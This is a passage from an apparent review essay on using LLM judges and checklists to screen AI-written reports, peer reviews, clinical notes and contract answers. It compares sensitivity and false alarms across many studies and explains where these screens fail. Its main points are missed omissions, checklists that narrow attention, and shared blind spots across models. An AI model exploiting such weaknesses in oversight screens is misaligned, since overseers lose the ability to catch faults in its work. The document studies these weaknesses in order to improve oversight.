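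The checklist raised average agreement between the models by 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The size of the gain depends on the statistic. For chatbot replies, Krippendorff's alpha across all 12 models rose from 0.06 to 0.45, while Fleiss' kappa rose only from 0.34 to 0.45. Correlation with human scores also improved for most models. On summaries, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but the best model, Mistral-Large, improved only from 0.52 to 0.55.

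Neither result shows that a checklist catches more faults. Two models can agree perfectly by flagging the same sound sections and missing every faulty one, which gives both a sensitivity of zero. A model's scores can also correlate highly with experts' grades even if it misses serious faults, provided those faults are rare. Suppose experts grade reports mainly on clarity but deduct three standard deviations for an invented result, which 1% of reports contain. A model that judged clarity perfectly and missed every invented result would still have a correlation of about 0.96 with the experts.

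An example from Lee and colleagues shows that a checklist can score text accurately but still be a poor screen. Human raters gave a chatbot reply the top mark for naturalness. It scored 2 out of 5 on the rating scale but got seven "yes" answers out of eight on the checklist, or 0.88, much closer to the human rating. A screen that flagged every "no" would still have raised a false alarm.

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, found a larger gain in correlation on legal questions. Their method, DeCE, extracts the facts in a model's answer and compares each with an expert reference answer. It also turns the requirements in the reference into criteria and checks whether the model's answer meets them. *Thomson* (2026) describes both checks in more detail. DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with expert judgments, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score, and experts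 needed to revise only about 12% of the criteria. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) splits legal answers in a similar way. However, DeCE needs a correct answer to compare with, and a laboratory checking new research usually has only the logs and data behind it.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, examined when checklists help. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, and eight models used them to choose the better response in each of 885 pairs and to score 250 single responses from 1 to 5. Each model made every judgment ten times. In one setup, a model received the checklist only for cases where its verdicts varied.

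When models compared pairs of texts, this selective use of checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist type, and six of the eight models did worst with no checklist. When they scored texts singly, it made no significant difference in any combination. The single-score result matters more for triage, because there the model normally judges a section without another version to compare it with.

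The researchers then removed checklist items one at a time, using the smallest model. In the checklists that had reduced agreement with people, about 40% of the items each lowered agreement, though usually only slightly. In a sample of 102 of these items, more than 85% were usable, and most of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks. About 10% failed to address the response properly. The human scores may be part of the problem, since the experts who scored single responses often disagreed with one another. For example, an item about missing dates could reduce agreement with a rater who ignores dates, even if a laboratory wants dates checked.

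### The price of extra questions

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the two rates needed to assess a screen, with Claude 5.5 models as judges. One dataset, RAGTruth, has answers and summaries that older models wrote from source texts, and human annotators had marked any statements the sources didn't support. The researchers took 80 faithful responses and 80 with at least one unsupported statement. The other dataset, SummEdits, has summaries of chats and meetings that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the conversation. The judge either gave one overall verdict or answered a checklist, where a single "no" failed the response.

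| Method | RAGTruth: sensitivity | RAGTruth: specificity | SummEdits: sensitivity | SummEdits: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 88.1% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 91.1% |
| 3 questions | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| 6 questions | 96.2% | 55.6% | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| 10 questions | 95.0% | 41.2% | 83.6% | 76.7% |

On RAGTruth, a ten-question checklist caught about 7 more of every 100 faulty responses than the overall verdict did, but wrongly flagged 39 more of every 100 sound ones. If 1% of responses were faulty, precision would fall from 4.4% to 1.6%. Only about 0.2% of the extra flags would be correct, hardly better than picking at random from the responses the overall verdict had cleared.

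Three questions gave a better tradeoff. At the same prevalence, about 1.4% of their extra flags would be correct, which would barely justify reading them if one miss were as bad as 100 unnecessary readings. However, this estimate is based on a difference of only a few responses in each group.

The wording of the checklist questions explains much of the checklist's poor performance. One of the ten questions ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supported, and more than half of the faithful responses in the question-answering task failed it. Answering a question from several passages takes some inference, which the annotators had accepted. When the model was given the same ten requirements as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it cleared 75% of the faithful responses, compared with 41% using the checklist, apparently because one borderline inference did not outweigh everything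 else.

In another test, AI agents inspected simulated cloud systems and reported security weaknesses, and the researchers planted flaws in some of the reports. Judges using six hand-written questions per system caught every flaw and passed 96% of the correct reports. With twelve questions written by Claude Opus, they also caught every flaw but passed only 4% of the correct reports. Most of the questions that caused these false alarms asked for content the task hadn't required, such as advice on how to fix a weakness. Changing the judge made little difference, though all the judges were Claude models.

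With one set of model-generated questions, the judge cleared 5.6% of correct reports, and that figure didn't change after the model reviewed its own questions three times. Allowing one "no" per report raised it to 69%. Showing the model 36 reports with the right verdicts raised it to between 81% and 83%, and the judge still caught every flawed report it had caught before. A laboratory should therefore test its checklist on some reports that people have already read closely. If nearly all the sound reports fail a question, it probably asks for something they don't need.

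### A test on peer reviews

A screen for long documents has to find rare errors and put them near the top of a list. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested item-by-item checking and whole-text judging under these conditions, using factual errors in peer reviews of research papers. A review comment counts as an error if it misstates the paper, for example by complaining that an experiment is missing when the appendix reports it. The test does not cover whether a complaint is important or reasonable.

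The ReviewFact benchmark combines expert judgments from three earlier datasets and has 9,267 comments on 217 papers. People wrote most of the comments and AI systems wrote the rest. Errors appear in 4.8% of the comments on natural language processing (NLP) papers and 2.5% of those on natural science papers. The rate is higher in the small machine-learning part, at 46 of 216 comments (21%), because that part includes only comments that give reasons for a conclusion.

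In the whole-text approach, GPT-5.5 reads the paper and one comment and estimates the probability that the comment's main criticism is correct. It has to read the paper again for every comment, which takes a lot of compute. PremiseCheck, the alternative, divides the work between two models.

First, GPT-5.5 rewrites the comment as one to six explicit premises, without seeing the paper. One real comment complained that a technique was hard to reproduce because its authors had tested it only on Gopher, a model that isn't publicly available. Its premises might be that the paper reports tests only on Gopher and that the public can't use Gopher. Next, Jev, a cheap decision model, judges whether each premise is about the paper or about general knowledge. Jev returns only probabilities, not text. It then reads the paper with each premise and estimates the probability that the premise is true. The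 lowest of these probabilities becomes the comment's score. In the Gopher example, the first premise is false because an appendix reports results with a public model.

The table gives the AUROC of each approach as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

| Approach | NLP | Machine learning | Natural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on the whole comment | 63.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Jev on the whole comment | 49.9 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
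| PremiseCheck | 63.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 |

PremiseCheck matched GPT-5.5 at about half the cost. The comparison is most reliable for the NLP papers, because the other two parts have few errors and wide margins of uncertainty. All the scores are modest, partly because the task is hard and partly because the expert labels are imperfect. Three annotators examined 50 errors that PremiseCheck had ranked as unsuspicious in the NLP reviews and attributed 20 of them to questionable labels.

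Splitting helped the cheap model a great deal but didn't help the expensive one. GPT-5.5 scored 62.7 when it checked the premises itself and 63.2 on whole comments, and checking the premises cost three times as much. *MiniCheck* (2024) had found the same pattern with GPT-4, whose accuracy hardly changed when it checked claims in pieces, at two to four times the cost. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 61.0 on whole comments and 64.1 when it wrote premises for another decision model to check, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Splitting therefore seems to make up for a weak checker, and it probably wouldn't greatly improve the overall accuracy of a strong one.

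The rule for combining premise probabilities also affects the score. On the machine-learning reviews, an earlier version of PremiseCheck scored 61.8 when it used the lowest probability and 59.4 when it used the average. Averaging can hide a single false premise. A comment whose premises have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 averages 0.65, so it looks safer than a comment with three uncertain premises at 0.6. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) describes a related effect in medical grading. Splitting a criterion with several requirements allows partial credit, so the score can rise even though the response and the grader stay the same.

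Taking the lowest probability means that one false alarm is enough to reject a comment. Song and colleagues replaced Jev with a small model trained for fact-checking, which rejected many correct premises. Comments had 3.3 premises on average, and the small model scored 54.0 when checking premises, compared with 59.5 when judging whole comments. Asking whether the paper contradicts a premise, rather than whether it supports it, can reduce false alarms because it doesn't penalise details that the paper never mentions. On the NLP reviews, using eight versions of the contradiction question raised PremiseCheck's score from 63.1 to 67.6 at no extra cost.

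### The comments at the top of the list

PremiseCheck and GPT-5.5 had similar AUROCs, but for triage they differed more at the top of their rankings. Among the 5% of NLP comments that PremiseCheck ranked as most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection. GPT-5.5's top 5% was little better than random. This test's version of PremiseCheck used 16 phrasings of each question, half of them about contradiction.

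These figures give a rough estimate of how many errors a reader would find. The top 5% of the 6,466 NLP comments is about 320 comments. A random selection of that size would contain about 15 of the 308 errors, while PremiseCheck's would contain between 31 and 46. Its precision would be about 10% to 14%, but its selection would miss 85% to 90% of the errors.

Song and colleagues also simulated an area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews and in this case had time to check three comments per paper. The area chair would find an error in 40% of the papers that had one using PremiseCheck's ranking, compared with 29% using GPT-5.5's ranking.

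Both systems in the area-chair simulation received all the comments in a review together, which made whole-text judging much more competitive. GPT-5.5 scored 67.8 without extended reasoning, at about 8% of the cost of checking each comment separately with reasoning. PremiseCheck scored 69.0 at 20% of that cost, and the difference in accuracy wasn't significant. A laboratory that checks finished reports can usually batch its questions too, so whole-text judging may be the better choice because it is cheaper, unless the top of the ranking matters most.

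Averaging each comment's position in the two rankings gave the best score, 71.5, at 28% of the original cost. The rankings had a correlation of only 0.56, so each could correct some of the other's errors. This low correlation is more encouraging than the shared errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, perhaps because PremiseCheck changes the question as well as the model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* recommends that evaluations report, along with any gain in accuracy, how often judges repeat each other's errors compared with the rate expected if their errors were independent.

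The results may not carry over fully to AI-written research. Only 405 of the NLP comments came from AI systems, and 30 of those had errors, which is too few to show which approach does better on AI text. The comments are also short, with a median of 17 words in the NLP part, while a section of an agent's report may make dozens of claims. A laboratory would have to check those claims against logs and code instead of a published paper.

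### Why splitting helps

The clearest benefit of splitting a review comment into separate claims is that it makes hidden claims explicit. A reviewer who asks whether the authors tested other models may be implying that they didn't, and a cheap checker handles such implications badly. When people had already written out the premises, Jev scored 83.8 at checking them against the paper and GPT-5.5 scored 81.2. Both models scored much lower on whole comments, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out what a comment claims.

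A checklist also makes the model consider every item on it. In the cloud-security test by Asgari and colleagues, Claude Sonnet gave an overall pass to every report that left out an important finding, because it had not been told to check for completeness. In *TRACE BENCH* (2026), a test of how well models play fictional characters, free conversations covered 74% of the key points in a character's description, while conversations that followed a checklist covered nearly all of them.

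The benefit of item-by-item checking depends on which text the model splits into claims. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had four models compare answers with a reference text. The models detected common misconceptions at least as well when they split the answer into claims as when they judged it as a whole, and two of them did significantly better. But splitting the answer often missed that it was incomplete, because a list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of incomplete answers when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference.

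Splitting also gives the reader a specific reason to check. In one case, PremiseCheck flagged a reviewer's comment because Jev gave a probability of 4% to its premise that the paper had no summary of its takeaways. The authors had replied that each experiment section ended with one, which an area chair could settle by looking at the end of those sections. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) cautions that researchers still need to test whether such reasons help human fact-checkers or just give them more to read.

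### What gets lost

Rewriting a claim can change its meaning. Song and colleagues had annotators examine 50 false alarms from the NLP reviews, and 58% came from the rewriting step. Across all three fields, the most common fault was a premise that added something the reviewer hadn't claimed. Other premises referred to the wrong thing or depended on a vague quantity word. In one example, a comment apparently discussed a different paper, but GPT-5.5 rewrote "paper" as "the paper". The resulting premises were false about the paper under review, so PremiseCheck flagged a correct comment.

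The opposite error may be more dangerous. A model that splits a text can replace a false statement with a true one from memory, so the checker misses the error. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that such substitutions affected only 0.2% to 0.5% of claims under neutral instructions and arose mainly when the instructions allowed corrections. Even a low rate could matter if most of the altered claims were originally false. A laboratory can reduce the risk by telling the model never to correct the text and by showing the original passage beside each restated claim.

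*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* found that splitting a claim into parts improved accuracy only when each part came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence for each part did not help and sometimes reduced accuracy. Splitting too finely can also do harm. *CREDENCE* (2026) got better fact-checking results on all five of its datasets with its own splitting method than with one based on FActScore, and it attributes this partly to the noise that excessive splitting adds.

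Some claims depend on where something appears in a document. One reviewer correctly wrote that Section 1 of a paper didn't cite CLIP, an image-recognition model. The paper cited CLIP in Section 4, and Jev gave the reviewer's claim a probability of 4%, probably because it couldn't identify which section the citation was in.

Contradictions between sections are even harder to find. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for conflicting rules in documents that set out how AI models should behave. Two methods that checked the document section by section each found only one confirmed conflict, between two rules in the same section. Giving the model the whole document wasn't enough either, because nothing directed it to the rules that might conflict.

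The paper's own method, VeriSpec, links related rules wherever they appear. Before reporting a conflict, the model must give a case where the rules clash, argue that no response could satisfy them all, and show that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the problem. When the model skipped these steps and just reported conflicts among the linked rules, it produced 221 candidates, only three of which were real. VeriSpec cost about $11 per confirmed conflict, compared with about $16 for that simpler version and more than $58 for the section-based methods. A laboratory could do the same by collecting every passage about an experiment into one item, so that the model sees both figures when sections 4 and 17 conflict.

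## Planted-error tests and the problems that screens miss

A benchmark built on expert labels can count only the faults that the experts noticed. Researchers can avoid this limit by inserting errors into an existing text, keeping a list of them, and counting how many the reviewer reports. This measures sensitivity directly. False alarms are harder to measure, because a comment that matches none of the planted errors may be wrong or may point to a real fault in the original text, and it usually takes an expert to tell which.

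In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of 10 psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error. Litvak used a language model to match the review systems' comments to the planted errors, and spot-checked its decisions. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement about preregistration (publishing a research plan before collecting data) and its assurance that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission.

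| System | Planted errors caught | Comments made | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, but each extra catch took more comments. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught 19 more errors than Claude Opus 4.8 and made 285 more comments, or 15 for each extra catch. Litvak didn't score the comments that matched no planted error, so nobody knows how many were false alarms.

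The scores also depend on how hard the designer makes the errors. Models caught nearly all the errors in Litvak's first attempt, which led to a harder set with more deletions. No one knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers, so 71% does not estimate the share of real errors that GPT-5.5 would catch.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 24 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best combination, the open-source program OpenAIReview running GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the planted errors. Language models wrote and filtered these errors, so the set may favour mistakes that models notice easily. The researchers checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. They didn't measure precision either, but users of a public version disliked 283 of its comments,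 and a model attributed 109 of those dislikes to false alarms.

### Tests that include unaltered papers

Running the reviewer on an unaltered copy of each paper gives a rough idea of how often it raises false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers and also tested reviewers on the unaltered versions. With a long set of instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, a mixture of model judges and automatic checks classed fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers as clearly false.

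That percentage measures precision but not specificity, and it varied greatly by subject. Comments about mathematics were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general comments. A laboratory could reasonably require a computer check of any flag about mathematics before a scientist reviews it.

Detection rates are much lower in some tests. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system reported 27% of the errors. Some of the unreported errors appeared in that system's working log but not in its final review. A screen can avoid this loss by passing on every logged problem instead of writing a polished review.

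Planted-error tests also omit the judgments that people are most likely to contribute. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 70 papers. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as its novelty. On average, they raised nine concerns per paper, about things like scope and motivation, that no AI system raised. The AI systems wrote most of the comments on notation, claims, experiments and mathematics. A scientist who reads only flagged passages may therefore never consider whether the experiment was worth running or could answer the question.

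### Concerns about agent instruction files

The alternative to planting errors is to collect problems that people found in real work. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) did this in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* for agent instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a particular software project. A careless line in such a file can affect everything an agent does there, so these files are closely related to AI oversight.

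The researchers gathered 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about 446 proposed changes, and confirmed them by checking the facts, the discussion and whether the author later changed the file. Three AI review tools examined the same changes with access to the whole project. Codex recovered 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they recovered 6.9%.

Reviewing these files differs from reviewing code because no compiler or test can show that an instruction is unnecessary or missing. The largest group, 648 concerns, was about missing content, and the best tool recovered 27 of them. Another 146 concerns were that an instruction had no practical value, and the three tools recovered only one. They recovered at most five of the 98 concerns about whether a rule should exist. They recovered a slightly higher share, around 7%, of the concerns about outdated facts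 and commands that wouldn't run, which a reviewer can check.

A tool can also give false reassurance. In one change, the human reviewer objected to a reference to a folder that didn't exist, while OpenCode listed the folder structure as a strength. A scientist who sees an explanation like that beside a cleared item has less reason to check it.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 71% from planted errors, because the tools got no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers hadn't raised. People don't repeat one another's comments much either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A second human reviewer raised about 26% of the first one's criticisms, and a single AI reviewer raised about 27%. If human reviewers of instruction files overlap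 about as much, 3.9% is still very low.

Part of the shortfall may be due to cursory reviewing, since about a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. Yang and colleagues also used each product's standard review command, so their results don't show how a checklist with questions about missing or unnecessary rules would perform.

The problems missed in all these tests fall into four groups: omissions, faults that no checklist question covers, faults that can be seen only by comparing sections, and faults that can be recognized only with outside knowledge.

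### Omissions

Models can miss deletions even when they have the original text to compare. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, averaged 71%, and no model scored above 40% on code changes. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of deleting any, the three models they tested found nearly all the insertions.

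The models are from early 2025, so the scores are probably out of date, but the proposed explanation is still useful. A language model works by attending to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves nothing to attend to. Marking each gap raised the average scores of three models by 25% to 55%. A reviewer of a new report can't do this, because nobody knows where the gaps are.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a more realistic case by having models check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. They compared 293 notes that lacked a fact from the transcript, and 202 with added or altered content, with clean versions. They tested eight model judges with different designs. Depending on the design, the judges scored notes with added or altered content below the clean versions 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions,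 the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

Asking the judges whether anything was missing didn't help much. When they gave yes/no verdicts, they flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the clean ones. Rewording the question or taking several votes changed the number of flags but didn't make the judges usefully better at telling the two kinds of notes apart. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same weakness in models that corrected answer keys. The models caught 71% to 86% of planted wrong entries but only 10% to 15% of planted omissions.

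A better method is to list what the text should contain and then look for each item. When the model listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, it detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A cheaper version that did both steps in one prompt detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The likelihood ratios are about 9 and 6, compared with 1.3 for the general question. Both versions still missed most omissions, and neither reliably detected that a fact was missing from its proper place if the note mentioned it elsewhere.

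A laboratory can use this method wherever it has a source. For the AI research agent's report, the model could list every run in the log files and check that the report accounts for each one. A missing preregistration statement has no source to check against, but a standing question about preregistration would reveal the gap. Litvak didn't test such questions, although six hand-written questions caught every missing finding in the cloud-security test by Asgari and colleagues.

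These checks can also produce false alarms. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 37 of the experts' 260 comments on weaknesses were about an AI reviewer calling something missing that was in the paper. One AI reviewer complained that a paper on air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias, although the paper gave the equation for the correction. The model should therefore search the whole document before it flags an omission, even if it reviews everything else section by section.

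People may be better than the model at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, but about the same share of other errors. The task was different, but the result suggests that having people read some cleared sections could find faults that the model almost always misses.

### Faults that no question covers

A checklist can also stop a model from reporting a problem it would otherwise report. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* tested this with 64 short radiology descriptions, each containing a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. Four models mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked to report all significant findings. When they were asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule instead, the rate fell to 8% for GPT-4o, 9% for GPT-4o-mini, 48% for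 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The models were following their instruction, and a checklist question is the same kind of instruction. In a smaller set of 24 descriptions, a single question about the nodule cut reporting of the dangerous finding from 100% to almost zero. Asking more questions didn't reliably solve the problem. With three questions, Claude Haiku reported the finding 88% of the time, but the OpenAI models still never did. The shortest answers left out the most, which is a reason not to restrict a screening model to "yes" or "no".

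Whether the dangerous finding is reported also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 96% of cases even when the instructions forbade doing so, while GPT-5 left it out of every valid answer to a narrow instruction.

An open-ended second pass worked well in the one direct test. GPT-4o-mini wrote 24 nodule reports and left out the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was then told to compare each report with the original description and flag any critical omission, and it flagged all 24. It raised three false alarms on 24 descriptions with no such finding. A different model did the second pass, but the improvement probably came from the change of instruction, since GPT-4o-mini also reported the findings when asked an open question.

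This test is small and easy, because its 24 descriptions combined only six dangerous findings with four nodules and stated each finding plainly in a short text. If an open-ended pass wrongly flagged one sound section in eight, it would add about 2,500 false alarms to the laboratory's batch of 20,000 sections, where the checklist raised 990. One pass over each whole report would produce fewer false alarms, though it might also miss more problems.

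An open-ended pass also doesn't reliably catch the other kinds of missed problems. On clinical notes, a general question about omissions added little, and the instruction-file tools missed most of the concerns that humans raised, even though no checklist restricted them.

Detailed instructions can narrow a review and still help a model find more planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a review with 978 lines of instructions. The long version raised overall detection for all three models, by 0.8 to 40 percentage points, and each model also found more of the planted errors in the "general issues" category. But it roughly halved the number of general comments, which were rarely false. The test counted only planted errors, so it can't show whether the lost comments mattered. A shorter set of instructions did better than the long one in astrophysics with GPT-5.5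 (69% versus 61%) and slightly worse in machine learning (76% versus 81%).

### Faults visible only across sections

A running summary may help a model find contradictions between distant passages. OpenAIReview checks each passage against its neighbours and a summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far, then updates the summary. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5's sensitivity was 71.6% with this method, up from 59.8% when it read the whole paper in one pass. Detection rose from 67% to 83% for false claims and from 67% to 85% for flawed experiments, but hardly changed for local errors in equations, as one would expect if the summary helps with long-range problems. However, OpenAIReview averaged 19 comments per paper, compared with 3.7 for one-pass review, so some of the gain may come from commenting more.

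Running code is a more direct way to catch numerical errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted such errors in papers, including small differences between the abstract and the main text. In astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could also write and run short programs. In machine learning papers, which had fewer numbers to check, the improvement was too small to be significant. Linking related passages, as VeriSpec does with rules, is probably more suitable for finding contradictions in wording.

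### Faults that need outside knowledge

A reader who doesn't open a cited paper may not notice a false statement about it. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer called Skepthical that must retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the claims made about them. In astrophysics, it found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the same papers but never did, so requiring the lookup mattered more than making it available.

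Retrieval didn't help in machine learning, where Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors and the best other systems found 58% to 60%, probably because the models' training data already covered much of that literature. Training data can't cover the log files of a new experiment, so a laboratory's software should supply the relevant log with every question about a figure.

The customs of a field and the aims of a project are harder to look up. The weakness most often reported to Kim and colleagues, in 54 of 260 comments, was that AI reviewers criticised practices that specialists accept. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce its analysis, although the physics laboratory CERN normally keeps that material internal. Such criticisms are false alarms, but a model that lacks information about a field's requirements can also miss violations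 of them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer of instruction files could search a project's history for its conventions and then put specific questions to the people who maintain it. They haven't tested this. Until someone does, a laboratory should have a person decide whether a rule or an experiment is justified, whatever the model's verdict.

### Pooling different models

Combining flags from several models can recover misses of any kind if at least one model catches the fault. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, 20 more than the best single model. Running the same model three times added nothing. The two commercial tools caught only two further errors, and one of them, Refine.ink, cost about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, pooling six models raised sensitivity from 71.6% to 83.3%.

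The gains are smaller where the models miss the same problems. All of Litvak's systems missed the same seven deletions, and in 78% of the instruction-file changes, none of the three tools found any of the concerns that people had raised. Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers repeat one another more than people do. They compared each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. One AI reviewer made 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and three together made 46%.

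Pooling also collects every model's false alarms. The 11 systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments in total, while the best system alone made 512. If a scientist had to check them all, each of the 22 extra errors would require reading about 142 extra comments. Removing duplicates would lower that number, and some of the comments may describe real faults in the original papers, but a simple pool could easily use up the time the screen was supposed to save.

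Merging and checking the flags before anyone reads them may reduce the work they create for readers. Skepthical combines reports from models by three companies and checks many of the claims with code or retrieved papers. It made 106 comments on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% were clearly false. It found 71% of all planted errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning, but its advantage in sensitivity over a single model was less certain, because GPT-5.5 with the shorter instructions came within two percentage points of it in both fields.

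## Contract review tested against lawyers' judgments

Contract review lets researchers compare a screen with the judgments of experts who do the same work. It is already close to checklist review because contracts are long and lawyers ask the same questions about each one, such as who owns the intellectual property and when the agreement renews. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a company that checks its non-disclosure agreements this way. Each check pairs one company policy with one contract, and the company's own reviewers supplied or verified yes/no verdicts for 475 of these pairs.

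The experts are also expensive. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that senior lawyers often charge $2,000 to $3,000 an hour. Reviewing a company's contracts before buying it can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes just to confirm that there is no major problem. But a single fault can cost far more. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a dispute between a company called Perini and a casino owner. Their contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits), which led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the fee for the contract.

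### How LeMAJ checks an answer

The most detailed test of triage in this field is *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, published in October 2025. Six of its eleven authors work at Robin AI and the other five at Amazon Web Services. YesPress' *AI Legal Tech Players Compared* (2026) lists Robin AI among companies that sell AI tools to lawyers, so the six Robin AI authors have a commercial interest in the results.

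LeMAJ checks a language model's answers to questions about a contract, which makes it a small example of AI oversight. In the main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 wrote the answers and v2 checked them. The two versions may well share errors, so v2 is a weaker check than an unrelated model would be.

The checking model splits each answer into "legal data points", which are self-contained pieces of information, and tags each one. A point is incorrect if it contains a factual error or made-up information, irrelevant if it is true but doesn't bear on the question, and correct if it is true and relevant. The model then adds any important points the answer left out and tags them as missing.

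One example concerns the payment terms in a service agreement. The model gave these tags:

| Point | Tag |
|---|---|
| Payment terms depend on the schedule in the Statement of Services | Correct |
| Invoices are due within 45 days of receipt | Correct |
| The Order Form may specify different terms | Irrelevant |
| The supplier may suspend services if payment is late, unless the parties are in dispute | Missing |

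LeMAJ calculates two scores from these tags. Correctness is the number of correct points divided by the number of correct and incorrect points, which here is 2 ÷ 2, or 1. Relevance is an F1 score that penalises both irrelevant and missing points:

relevance = (2 × correct) ÷ (2 × correct + irrelevant + missing)

The payment answer scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. It contains no false statement, but a lawyer who relied on it wouldn't learn that the supplier could stop work.

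The design follows interviews with four lawyers about how they review a colleague's work. One compares each sentence of the answer with the contract. Another lists the elements the answer should include. For example, if a clause has five exceptions, the lawyer checks for all five. A third searches the contract for keywords to find anything the answer missed. These habits resemble the list-then-check method that worked best for finding omissions in clinical notes.

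Splitting each answer into points also helped lawyers agree, at least about facts. Two legal experts assessed 150 answers, first on a five-step scale and then point by point. They agreed on correctness for 77% of answers when using the scale and 88% when judging individual points. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because an answer with no incorrect points automatically gets 1, whereas on the scale one lawyer might choose "completely correct" and the other "mostly correct".

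Agreement on relevance rose by only one answer, from 53% to 54%. Relevance includes omissions, so the reference standard is least reliable for the faults that are hardest for models to detect. A laboratory would probably have the same difficulty if it asked two scientists which details an agent's report should have included.

### Why the triage test doesn't show safe clearing

In the triage test, LeMAJ cleared an answer if its correctness score was 1 and its relevance score was at least 0.80 for Robin AI's own contracts, or 0.85 for contracts from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. Lawyers rated the cleared answers highly.

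| Contracts | Answers | Cleared | Lawyers' correctness rating | Lawyers' relevance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin AI's (nine types) | 870 | 270 | 0.97 to 1, depending on type | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| LegalBench | 150 | 51 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

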